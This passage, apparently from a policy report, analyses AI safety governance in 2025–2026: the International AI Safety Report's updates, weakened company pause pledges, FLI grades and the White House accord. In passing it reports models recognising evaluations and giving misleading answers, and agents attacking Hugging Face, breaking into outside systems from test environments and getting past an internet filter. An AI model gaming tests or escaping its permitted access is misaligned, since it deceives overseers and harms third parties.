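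Bengio cautioned that nobody outside OpenAI could yet study o3's performance on open-ended work, and that he had no information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

Bengio and colleagues reported in the first update that by October 2025, leading models typically used the method behind o3, which combined the new training with extra computing power for each answer. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, had risen from about 40% in late 2024 to over 60%. Several models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an opinion piece published the same day, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote that reasoning models had been a recent development with uncertain implications in January, but by October were "background infrastructure" that millions of people used every day.

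The January report's caution about open-ended work held up much better than the scores. The best AI agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in realistic customer service simulations and 30% in a simulated software firm. The best model completed only 12% of open-ended web tasks such as planning trips. Large workplace experiments found that developers with AI tools completed 26% more tasks, but in a smaller trial 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with them. Statements that evidence is missing seem to stay true longer than scores, probably because realistic studies take time, while a company can run a benchmark overnight.

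Even the scores may have overstated the models' abilities, because the models had apparently memorised some of the questions. The first update mentions an analysis in which models' output matched up to 35% of the text of SWE-bench Verified problems word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding tests.

The figures for longer tasks are harder to compare across publications. The first update reports that the 50% time horizon rose from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. In their opinion piece, Bengio and colleagues give a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August, a shorter period that started later. In the second edition, they write that agents can "reliably" complete tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before. The February figure of half an hour is presumably lower than the October figure of over two hours because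 it requires a success rate well above 50%, so the difference doesn't show that AI got worse. The October figure was soon out of date, because Claude Opus 4.5 far exceeded it in METR's January 2026 table.

A finding about testing changed even faster. By October, a "small number" of studies had documented models that recognized when they were being evaluated and produced misleading answers. Bengio and colleagues stressed that this evidence came mainly from laboratories and that its implications for real use were very uncertain. In February, they wrote that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

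These two statements are compatible, since a behaviour can become more common while most of the evidence for it still comes from laboratories. But the emphasis changed considerably in 111 days. This matters especially for the Seoul commitments, because a company that promises to stop at a capability threshold has to be able to measure the capability. An official who relied on the October update in January would have had a milder picture of the problem than the same team was about to publish.

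### Thirty countries become twenty-nine

The report has already survived one change of government in Britain, which runs it. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government commissioned it, and British ministers kept funding the secretariat's staff and writing forewords after Labour won the July 2024 election.

The report received less support in Washington. Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce, a nominee from the Biden years, sat on the panel for the interim report and the first edition, which came out nine days after President Trump took office. The second edition was the first that the Trump administration had to decide whether to back, and it declined, according to the opinion post *Disappointed But Not Surprised*.

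The first edition had nominees from 30 countries and, separately, from the UN, the EU and the OECD. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the summary of the second edition on Bengio's website, lists 29 countries and the same three organisations, which makes 32 nominees. The United States is the only country to have left, and China is among those that stayed. The change is easy to miss in the press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), which refers to "more than 30 countries and international organisations". The second Key Update still gave the number of countries as 30 on 25 November 2025.

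The post treats the American refusal as a serious setback because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in the United States. Politically, that seems right, since no other government has as much power over the companies whose models the report describes. The scientific loss is smaller, because nominees can comment but have no veto, and American researchers continued to write and advise. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both editions. OpenAI was not listed as a reviewer of the first edition but reviewed the second. Zhipu, the only Chinese developer among the first edition's reviewers, was not among the second's.

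At Bletchley, countries agreed to support one report and nominate experts for it, and the United States did both. Nobody had asked countries to commit to a series, so the US government did not break a promise by declining. A host can get a quick agreement by asking for little, but the series now needs new support for every edition.

It is unclear whether the Key Updates continued after February 2026. The Australian Government page, last updated on 1 June 2026, still described the November update as the second of two since January 2025. A gap until June would be little evidence that the updates had stopped, because the first update of 2025 did not appear until October.

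### Speed, disagreement and use

Shorter reviews are risky because much of the newest AI research has not been peer reviewed, and a team that wants to report it within months may give a weak result the authority of an international panel. In their opinion piece, Bengio and colleagues answer that the updates keep the report's high standards, its expert input and the backing of the same governments. The panel did comment on both updates. But Bengio and colleagues are vouching for their own work, and the shorter lists of reviewers give some reason for doubt.

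The way the International AI Safety Report presents its sources is better evidence of care. It marks with an asterisk every reference that an AI company published and every preprint with at least half its authors at such companies. The figure on prompt injection, for example, uses numbers that developers reported about their own models. On biological weapons, the report says that many studies lack peer review or independent replication, and that researchers still dispute whether current systems would substantially help a realistic attacker.

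The contributors do not claim to agree on everything. The interim report has a separate section for differing views, and the contributors to the first edition wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The post on the American refusal calls the report "the international scientific consensus", a stronger claim than the contributors agreed to. They can finish sooner because they can print a disagreement instead of resolving it. The drawback is that a government can welcome the report, write its foreword and still reject any finding it dislikes.

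There is little direct evidence that policymakers have used the updates. The Australian government posted the second update on its industry department's website, which shows only that officials thought it worth circulating. Ministers have praised the full editions in forewords and press releases, but this is weak evidence of use because ministers tend to praise reports they paid for or are about to host. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was more specific in the second edition, citing model evaluations, capability thresholds and "if-then" safety commitments as practical approaches. It is hard to identify a law or an official decision that either Key Update changed.

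In an interview with Transformer about the second edition, *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'*, Bengio said that AI was still advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks. He did not expect treaties from the India summit, but he thought such events helped countries coordinate informally.

### The United Nations starts its own report

On 1 July 2026, a second international body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published a scientific review of AI. Scientists and other experts from all five UN regions wrote the *Preliminary Report*. Its main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, much as Bengio had said in February. It also describes what Bengio's team had called the evidence dilemma. This overlap is unsurprising, since Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa issued the message that accompanied the UN report.

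Bengio's team limited the second edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel's review. They dropped the first edition's material on bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, and the main text shrank from about 214 pages to 146. The UN panel covers seven domains, including human rights and democracy, the environment, child safety, and uses of AI in health, education and agriculture.

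The division is far from complete, because the UN panel also covers the core subjects of Bengio's report: the science of AI, security, and how to manage the technology. Two annual reviews may confirm each other's findings, but they also compete for the same experts' time and ministers' attention.

The UN has wider political reach. Bengio's second edition is backed by 29 countries, while all 193 UN member states were invited to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the UN panel's report informed that meeting. If governments start treating the UN's review as the standard one, they could let Bengio's lapse without any formal decision, because no treaty or budget line obliges them to continue it.

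The UN panel has adopted a similar publishing schedule. It plans an annual report, with shorter thematic briefs on emerging or fast-moving issues in between. The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

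## Commitments weakened, kept or renewed in 2025 and 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop work whenever its own safeguards fell short. Three weeks earlier, Bengio's team had warned that tests before release could miss dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's framework was the oldest in the industry and had scored highest in SaferAI's ratings, so Anthropic was the company most likely to keep a pause pledge that had no legal force.

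### Anthropic's pledge, before and after

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of if-then rules that matched each capability threshold to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, regardless of what other companies did.

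Anthropic loosened the rules around its pledge to pause well before it changed the pledge itself. In October 2024 it began to allow six months' worth of improvements to a model between full evaluations, instead of three. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 security standard, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers the standard had to stop. Some of its reasons were good; for instance, testing every three months had left staff too little time to improve the tests. Still, several of these changes made a pause less likely.

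Version 3.0 removed that sentence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model it is building, it will delay the model until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay its own model until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

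Anthropic might finish a highly capable model while two rivals are a month behind, one of which has published a convincing case that its model is safe and the other nothing. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this situation, because it would have no clear lead and couldn't show that all its competitors were careful. People worried about a race between companies find this situation the most alarming. Uncertainty also makes Anthropic's two promises to delay less likely to apply, because both require strong evidence about other companies' secrets.

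The definition of "highly capable" narrows the promises further. For now, it covers only models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that falls short of this threshold might still give serious help to a biological weapons programme. For such a model, Anthropic promises safeguards at least as strong as its present ASL-3 protections, but it no longer commits to stopping if those safeguards turn out to be too weak.

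Anthropic offered more disclosure in return. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report on all its public models, explaining whether it thinks their benefits justify their risks. It promised to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the risks of rivals' models to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Outside experts must review a report that covers a highly capable model and omits important information. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap for its safety work, but describes the contents as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

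Later revisions have been mixed. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's record of updates, version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also reported that it had met two roadmap goals. One was only to launch, not complete, a set of ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects.

### Four pledges beside the Seoul text

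In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing conditions about competitors. The pause pledge all four signed in Seoul has no exception for what competitors do.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later wording | Compared with Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause if safeguards are not ready | 2026: delay only with a clear lead, or if all close competitors are demonstrably careful | Contradicts it |
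| OpenAI | 2023: stop developing a model that remains a critical risk after safeguards | 2025: halt at critical thresholds, but possibly lower the required safeguards if a rival acts without them | Narrows it |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: halt if protections are inadequate | 2025: adoption of the protocols may depend on other companies | Narrows it |
| Meta | No framework before Seoul | 2025: stop if mitigations fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Reinterprets it |

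Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower its own requirements only after confirming that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's change, because OpenAI's commitment applies until a rival releases such a system, while Anthropic's applies only when every developer close behind is acting responsibly or none is close behind.

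Google DeepMind's clause is shorter and harder to assess. It does not withdraw the pledge, but a reader can't tell how many other companies would have to adopt similar protocols before Google considered itself bound. A pledge to pause also depends on someone having the authority to order the pause, and the people with the most authority usually have the most to lose from it. The Future of Life Institute says that nobody outside Google knows which internal body, if any, could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. It also urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's safety advisers.

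Read literally, Meta's wording is compatible with the Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own thresholds. But the word "uniquely" implicitly makes Meta's threshold depend on competitors' models. If another company's model already enables the same catastrophe, Meta's model does not uniquely enable it, so Meta has no duty to stop.

Anthropic's case is different because its new policy permits what the Seoul text forbids. In the example of the two rivals, Anthropic could judge its model's risk to be intolerably high, fail to reduce it, and release the model without breaking its policy. But the Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they explained why in public, and Anthropic did so at length. Even the strictest sentence in the Seoul commitments therefore required little more than public notice of a change.

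### Why Anthropic changed its mind, and whether the reasons hold

Anthropic (2026) published its reasons on the same day as the policy. The company had expected its thresholds to settle arguments about risk, but found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

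The US government had also become less interested in safety and more in competitiveness. And some of the safeguards that Anthropic expected to need later might be impossible for one company to provide. For example, Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

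Anthropic's main argument in the policy is that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

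The argument from unclear thresholds is the weaker one. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway and, by its own account, found the burden reasonable. The old policy was therefore workable even when thresholds were unclear. A company can respond to unclear thresholds by writing better ones or by continuing to err on the side of caution, without abandoning the pause.

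The argument from competition is harder to answer. A company that pauses while close rivals continue removes only the risk from its own models, and the total risk could rise if customers move to a less careful rival. A pause might still alarm governments or other companies into acting. Anthropic had hoped for something like this in 2023, when it expected that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade others. By 2026 it had concluded that they were unlikely to be persuaded. That may well be right, but Anthropic had never had to test it by pausing at one of its own thresholds.

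The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable. He credited the company with candour, since he thinks it better to break a commitment openly than quietly later. This seems a fair judgement, but outsiders who trusted the first version now have less reason to trust the disclosures that replaced it.

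Conditional pledges have a further weakness. If two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can carry on without breaking their promises. For them to stop, one has to go first or somebody has to enforce a common date. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. As the Future of Life Institute points out, each made this depend on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on verifiable terms. None offered to go first, and none defined what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

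### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute published its finding on pause pledges in its summer 2026 AI Safety Index, which grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Its staff collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey, to which five replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F against absolute standards, each in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

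| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The reviewers called the changes to the pledges a "moving goalpost" and wrote that they had undermined frameworks "across the board". The institute told Anthropic to reverse its change. Yet Anthropic still has the best grade for its safety framework, and its overall grade is the same C+ as in the winter 2025 edition. The reviewers may have thought that the Risk Reports partly made up for the lost pledge, or that the other frameworks were even worse. The overall grade alone does not show that the leading company withdrew its most demanding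 promise.

The grades have other limits. The institute could not verify what companies reported about themselves, and it acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. They also seem to have graded some companies partly on the regulations those companies face. The institute credited Z.ai with a framework in 2025, but now says the company has published none and owes its rating largely to Chinese regulation.

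The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI policy, and two of the index's 37 indicators depend on how companies respond to the institute itself. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The other is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Two indicators are too few to explain the gap between a C+ and an F, but a company could reasonably object to losing credit for disagreeing with the organisation that assesses it. One of the seven reviewers also runs a group that lobbies for AI regulation.

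The finding on pause pledges depends less on judgement than the grades do, because readers can compare Anthropic's two policies and Anthropic doesn't deny the change. But the "weakened or voided" category covers quite different cases, from OpenAI's limited exception to Anthropic's withdrawal.

### The pauses of summer 2026

Within weeks of the index, companies that had weakened their pledges stopped some of their work anyway. In July 2026, a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems from test environments that turned out to have internet access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four such cases at Anthropic by late September and says Meta had also reported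 a testing incident.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in its framework. Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. It held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

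In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended other training, testing and use of its most capable models where these involved tools. A few days later, OpenAI announced that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

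The published commitments best explain the step of 7 August. OpenAI had named a threshold in advance, found that a model might have reached it, and restricted work on the model, which is roughly how a safety framework should operate. But less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had concluded that its own agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack, so even here an incident may have made the company more willing to apply its rules. The threshold also did not delay the model's release for long. OpenAI classified Astra as critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, reserving its most powerful cyber abilities for a small group.

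The other pauses match the incidents much better than any pledge. OpenAI stopped its September training within days of an agent's escape, and Anthropic halted the type of testing from which its models had escaped. The competitor clauses of version 3.0, which concern catastrophic risk from highly capable models, did not require Anthropic to do so. The reported reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was that it did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. That is a problem with the model's behaviour, whereas most thresholds depend on capability.

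The effect of outside pressure is hard to separate from that of the incidents that caused it. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI was acting under public scrutiny from the start. Some of the pressure came after all the pauses had begun, so it cannot explain why they started. On 29 September, for example, a legal non-profit in California sued OpenAI over the attack, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

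The incidents therefore best explain when the companies stopped and what they stopped, and the commitments clearly contributed only in August. That is a limited success for voluntary restraint, because a pause pledge should take effect before a model does harm, and these pauses mostly came afterwards. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, makes the same complaint about the companies' warning systems, noting that the companies discovered virtually all the cases of misbehaving agents after the fact.

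The pauses weaken one part of Anthropic's argument from February, because two close competitors each stopped valuable work without waiting for the other. But the pauses lasted only weeks and covered only some of the work, so they provide little evidence that a company could sustain a pause for a year.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of new models until safeguards caught up, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. About two weeks later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The name reflects an executive order issued the same day, directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The accord is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White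 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The one-page accord took less time than any of the earlier agreements. It took five days, counting from 24 September, when Axios was already reporting the planned White House meeting, though private drafting may have begun earlier. The 2023 commitments took 78 days. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the company leaders had drawn up the list of principles themselves, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

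The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, which reproduces much of the wording, lists four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that it doesn't hack or enter systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that any faults are fixed
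- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports

The clause on hacking is plainly a response to the summer's incidents, and the 2023 text had nothing like it. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. They did not mention slowing down, although two of the companies had called for it that month.

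Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", but its four layers give no company the right to inspect another. Each company examines itself through its own auditor and board committee. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audits. A company would still be complying if its auditor found that its controls had failed and reported this only to the board committee.

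In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticises the pact's wording. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and he says nobody can show such a statement to be false. He finds the firmer word "will" only near the end, where they promise to meet. He is mostly right, but he gives too little weight to a later sentence, in which the signatories declare that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. The obligation is about as weak as in 2023.

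### Measured against the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, aimed at particular companies and open to public checking. The accord best meets the second recommendation. It has six signatories instead of sixteen, and most of them build frontier models. All six except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in July 2023, are not signatories, and Nvidia is an odd fit because its main business is chips.

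The accord is less precise than the 2023 commitments. Critics quoted in Nautilus point out that the signatories did not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. Wang and colleagues divided the 2023 text into 30 indicators. It would be hard to divide the accord into even ten, and most of those would concern whether a team, an auditor or a committee existed. The published wording also drops the 2023 promises about watermarks, bounties and public reports on new models.

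The result for public checking is mixed. An external auditor is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which the White House had named nobody to check. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories set up no common auditor or testing method. Each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement that weakened earlier promises of outside review. Sanger writes that the companies also agreed to embed outside experts with the power to blow the whistle, but the four layers contain no such promise. Sanger may have had in mind Amodei and Altman's commitment, earlier in the month, to embedded evaluators at their own companies.

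Sanger also quotes Ben Buchanan, who he says helped write the 2023 pledge and who has since consulted for Anthropic. Buchanan says the Biden administration knew that voluntary pledges would not be enough, so it followed them with an executive order. Trump moved in the opposite direction. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its summary *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), notes that in June he ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, and describes the accord as a turn towards self-policing.

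### What has happened under the accord since

On 4 October Trump announced a task force of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. It adopted its charter on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The 120 days end on 12 February 2027 if counted from the charter.

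The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. They accepted deadlines on 3 December, 65 days later, at a meeting with members of the task force. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
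| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls on alignment and on unexpected access to other systems |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". Judging by the effect of the Seoul deadline, the dates make the agreement considerably better. The first deadline comes 93 days after the signing, less than half the time the Seoul signatories had.

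Only some of these promises will be easy to check. Announcements are public, so anyone will be able to see on 1 January whether all six companies have described a process for their controls. Outsiders can confirm that a company has hired an auditor only if the company or the auditor says so. The minimum standards are internal, which makes them harder to check, and a company that only aims to hold a committee meeting doesn't break its promise if the meeting never happens.

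## Whether speed cost legal force, compared with binding rules of the same years

The White House accord of September 2026 took five days and created no legal duty. It fits a common suspicion that governments give up legal force to reach agreements quickly. The table compares the four fast texts with five others from the same years that are at least partly binding. Doublings are the production time divided by 207 days.

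| Text | Days | Doublings | Obligation | Precision | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 78 | 0.4 | None | Mixed | Nobody |
| Executive Order 14110 | 101 | 0.5 | Binding on agencies and, in part, on developers | High for the reporting duty | Commerce Department |
| Hiroshima Code | 163 | 0.8 | None | Mostly low | Nobody until 2025, when the OECD began collecting reports |
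| International AI Safety Report (interim) | About 200 | 1.0 | None, as it contains no promises | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Seoul commitments | 201 | 1.0 | None | High for the deadline, otherwise mixed | Nobody |
| California's SB 53 | 265 | 1.3 | Full | Mixed | State attorney general, without routine checks |
| EU Code of Practice | 283 | 1.4 | Voluntary to sign, but the duties behind it are law | Fairly high | EU AI Office |
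| Council of Europe convention | 774 | 3.7 | Binding on states that ratify it, once in force | Low | Conference of the parties |
| EU AI Act | 1,178 | 5.7 | Full | Mixed | European Commission and national authorities |

The row for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, illustrates the calculation. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the bill dates from 7 January 2025 and became law on 29 September, 265 days later. With a doubling time of 207 days, that is 1.28 doublings, or between 1.1 and 1.6 across the confidence interval. With the 89-day doubling time that METR found for models released since 2024, it is about three.

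Other start dates would change some rows. The count for the executive order begins on 21 July 2023, when the White House said it was preparing one. Counting from the chief executives' meeting in May would give 179 days. SB 53 replaced SB 1047, which the same senator introduced in February 2024, and counting from then would give about 600 days. The convention's count begins with its drafting committee's first meeting in April 2022. The AI Act's count ends at publication, to match the other texts.

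The slower texts in the table tend to be more legally binding. But nine prominent texts are a small and unrepresentative sample, and several cases from the same years don't fit the pattern.

### Quick texts with force and slow ones without

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but one part applied to companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president demand information from industry, to make developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training plans, their protections for the weights and their red-teaming results.

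President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was quickly made, precise and partly binding. It lasted 448 days, until Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. A president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, so legal force did not help it outlast the voluntary White House commitments.

The order's threshold did outlast the order. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same wording the order used.

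The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for companies to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, which is binding (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Drafting began with a meeting on 30 September 2024, and the Commission published the text on 10 July 2025, 69 days after the date set in the Act. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to it, whereas a company that refused to sign the Seoul commitments took on no obligations.

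The code gets its force from the Act, and 1,541 days, or 7.4 doublings, passed between the Commission's proposal of the Act and the code's publication. Once a legislature has taken years to create a general duty, however, experts can write the details in months and revise them later, which seems a good way to combine speed with force.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted its convention on AI on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. As a treaty, it has the most binding form international law allows, but it takes effect only after five ratifications, including three from member states. A year after the signing ceremony, it still lacked enough ratifications. Its provisions are also general, and each party may decide how to address private companies, so the Seoul commitments probably mattered more to an AI developer in 2025.

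The OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima Code was slow to set up and non-binding. It opened 629 days after the G7 leaders' mandate, more than twice the time California needed for SB 53. The OECD still does not check the answers it receives.

New York's amendments to its frontier AI law took 78 days, exactly as long as the White House commitments, but they have full legal force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature that it would amend the act. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is dated 8 January 2026. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

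New York could move quickly because California had done most of the drafting. The two laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words and list the same ten topics for a safety framework. The G7 had also saved time by reusing the White House text.

### Speed, authority or consent

At least three things could explain why the fast texts are weak. Speed may be the cause, if drafters with only weeks to work leave out definitions, auditors and penalties. The drafters may have lacked the legal authority to impose duties, however long they took. Or the companies may have been willing to accept only what they already did, in which case any text needing their consent would have required no more than that.

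The two state bills allow a rough test of the effect of speed, because their earlier versions can be compared with later ones that had more time. Both bills became weaker over time. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes that lawmakers had made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

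Amendments also weakened New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to the conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

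More time gave opponents more chances to object, and both legislatures made concessions. This is evidence against the idea that drafters would have added penalties to the voluntary texts if they had worked longer. It doesn't show that haste produces strong rules, because sponsors often start by asking for more than they expect to get. Speed more plausibly explains vague wording, since agreeing on what counts as "robust" takes time.

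If legal force depends on authority, the same drafters working at the same pace should write stronger rules when they have legal power. The Biden administration's record offers something close to a test of this. The administration obtained promises in 78 days without a statute, then used the Defense Production Act to impose a reporting duty in 101 days. The G7 has no power to legislate, so it could not have imposed anything.

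Legal authority explains less about why the Seoul text was voluntary. The British and South Korean governments could each have proposed a law at home, and South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law seven months after the summit. Britain therefore chose a voluntary text partly out of preference, which it had stated in policy papers before ChatGPT was released.

Negotiating drafts showing what companies struck out, together with records of what they did before signing, would be the best evidence of how needing their consent affected the commitments. No such drafts are public for the White House or Seoul texts. The finished texts offer some evidence that companies agreed only to what they were already doing, since the core of the Seoul commitments followed three companies' existing policies. But up to six other signatories wrote their first frameworks between the summit and the deadline,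 so some companies agreed to more than they were doing at the time.

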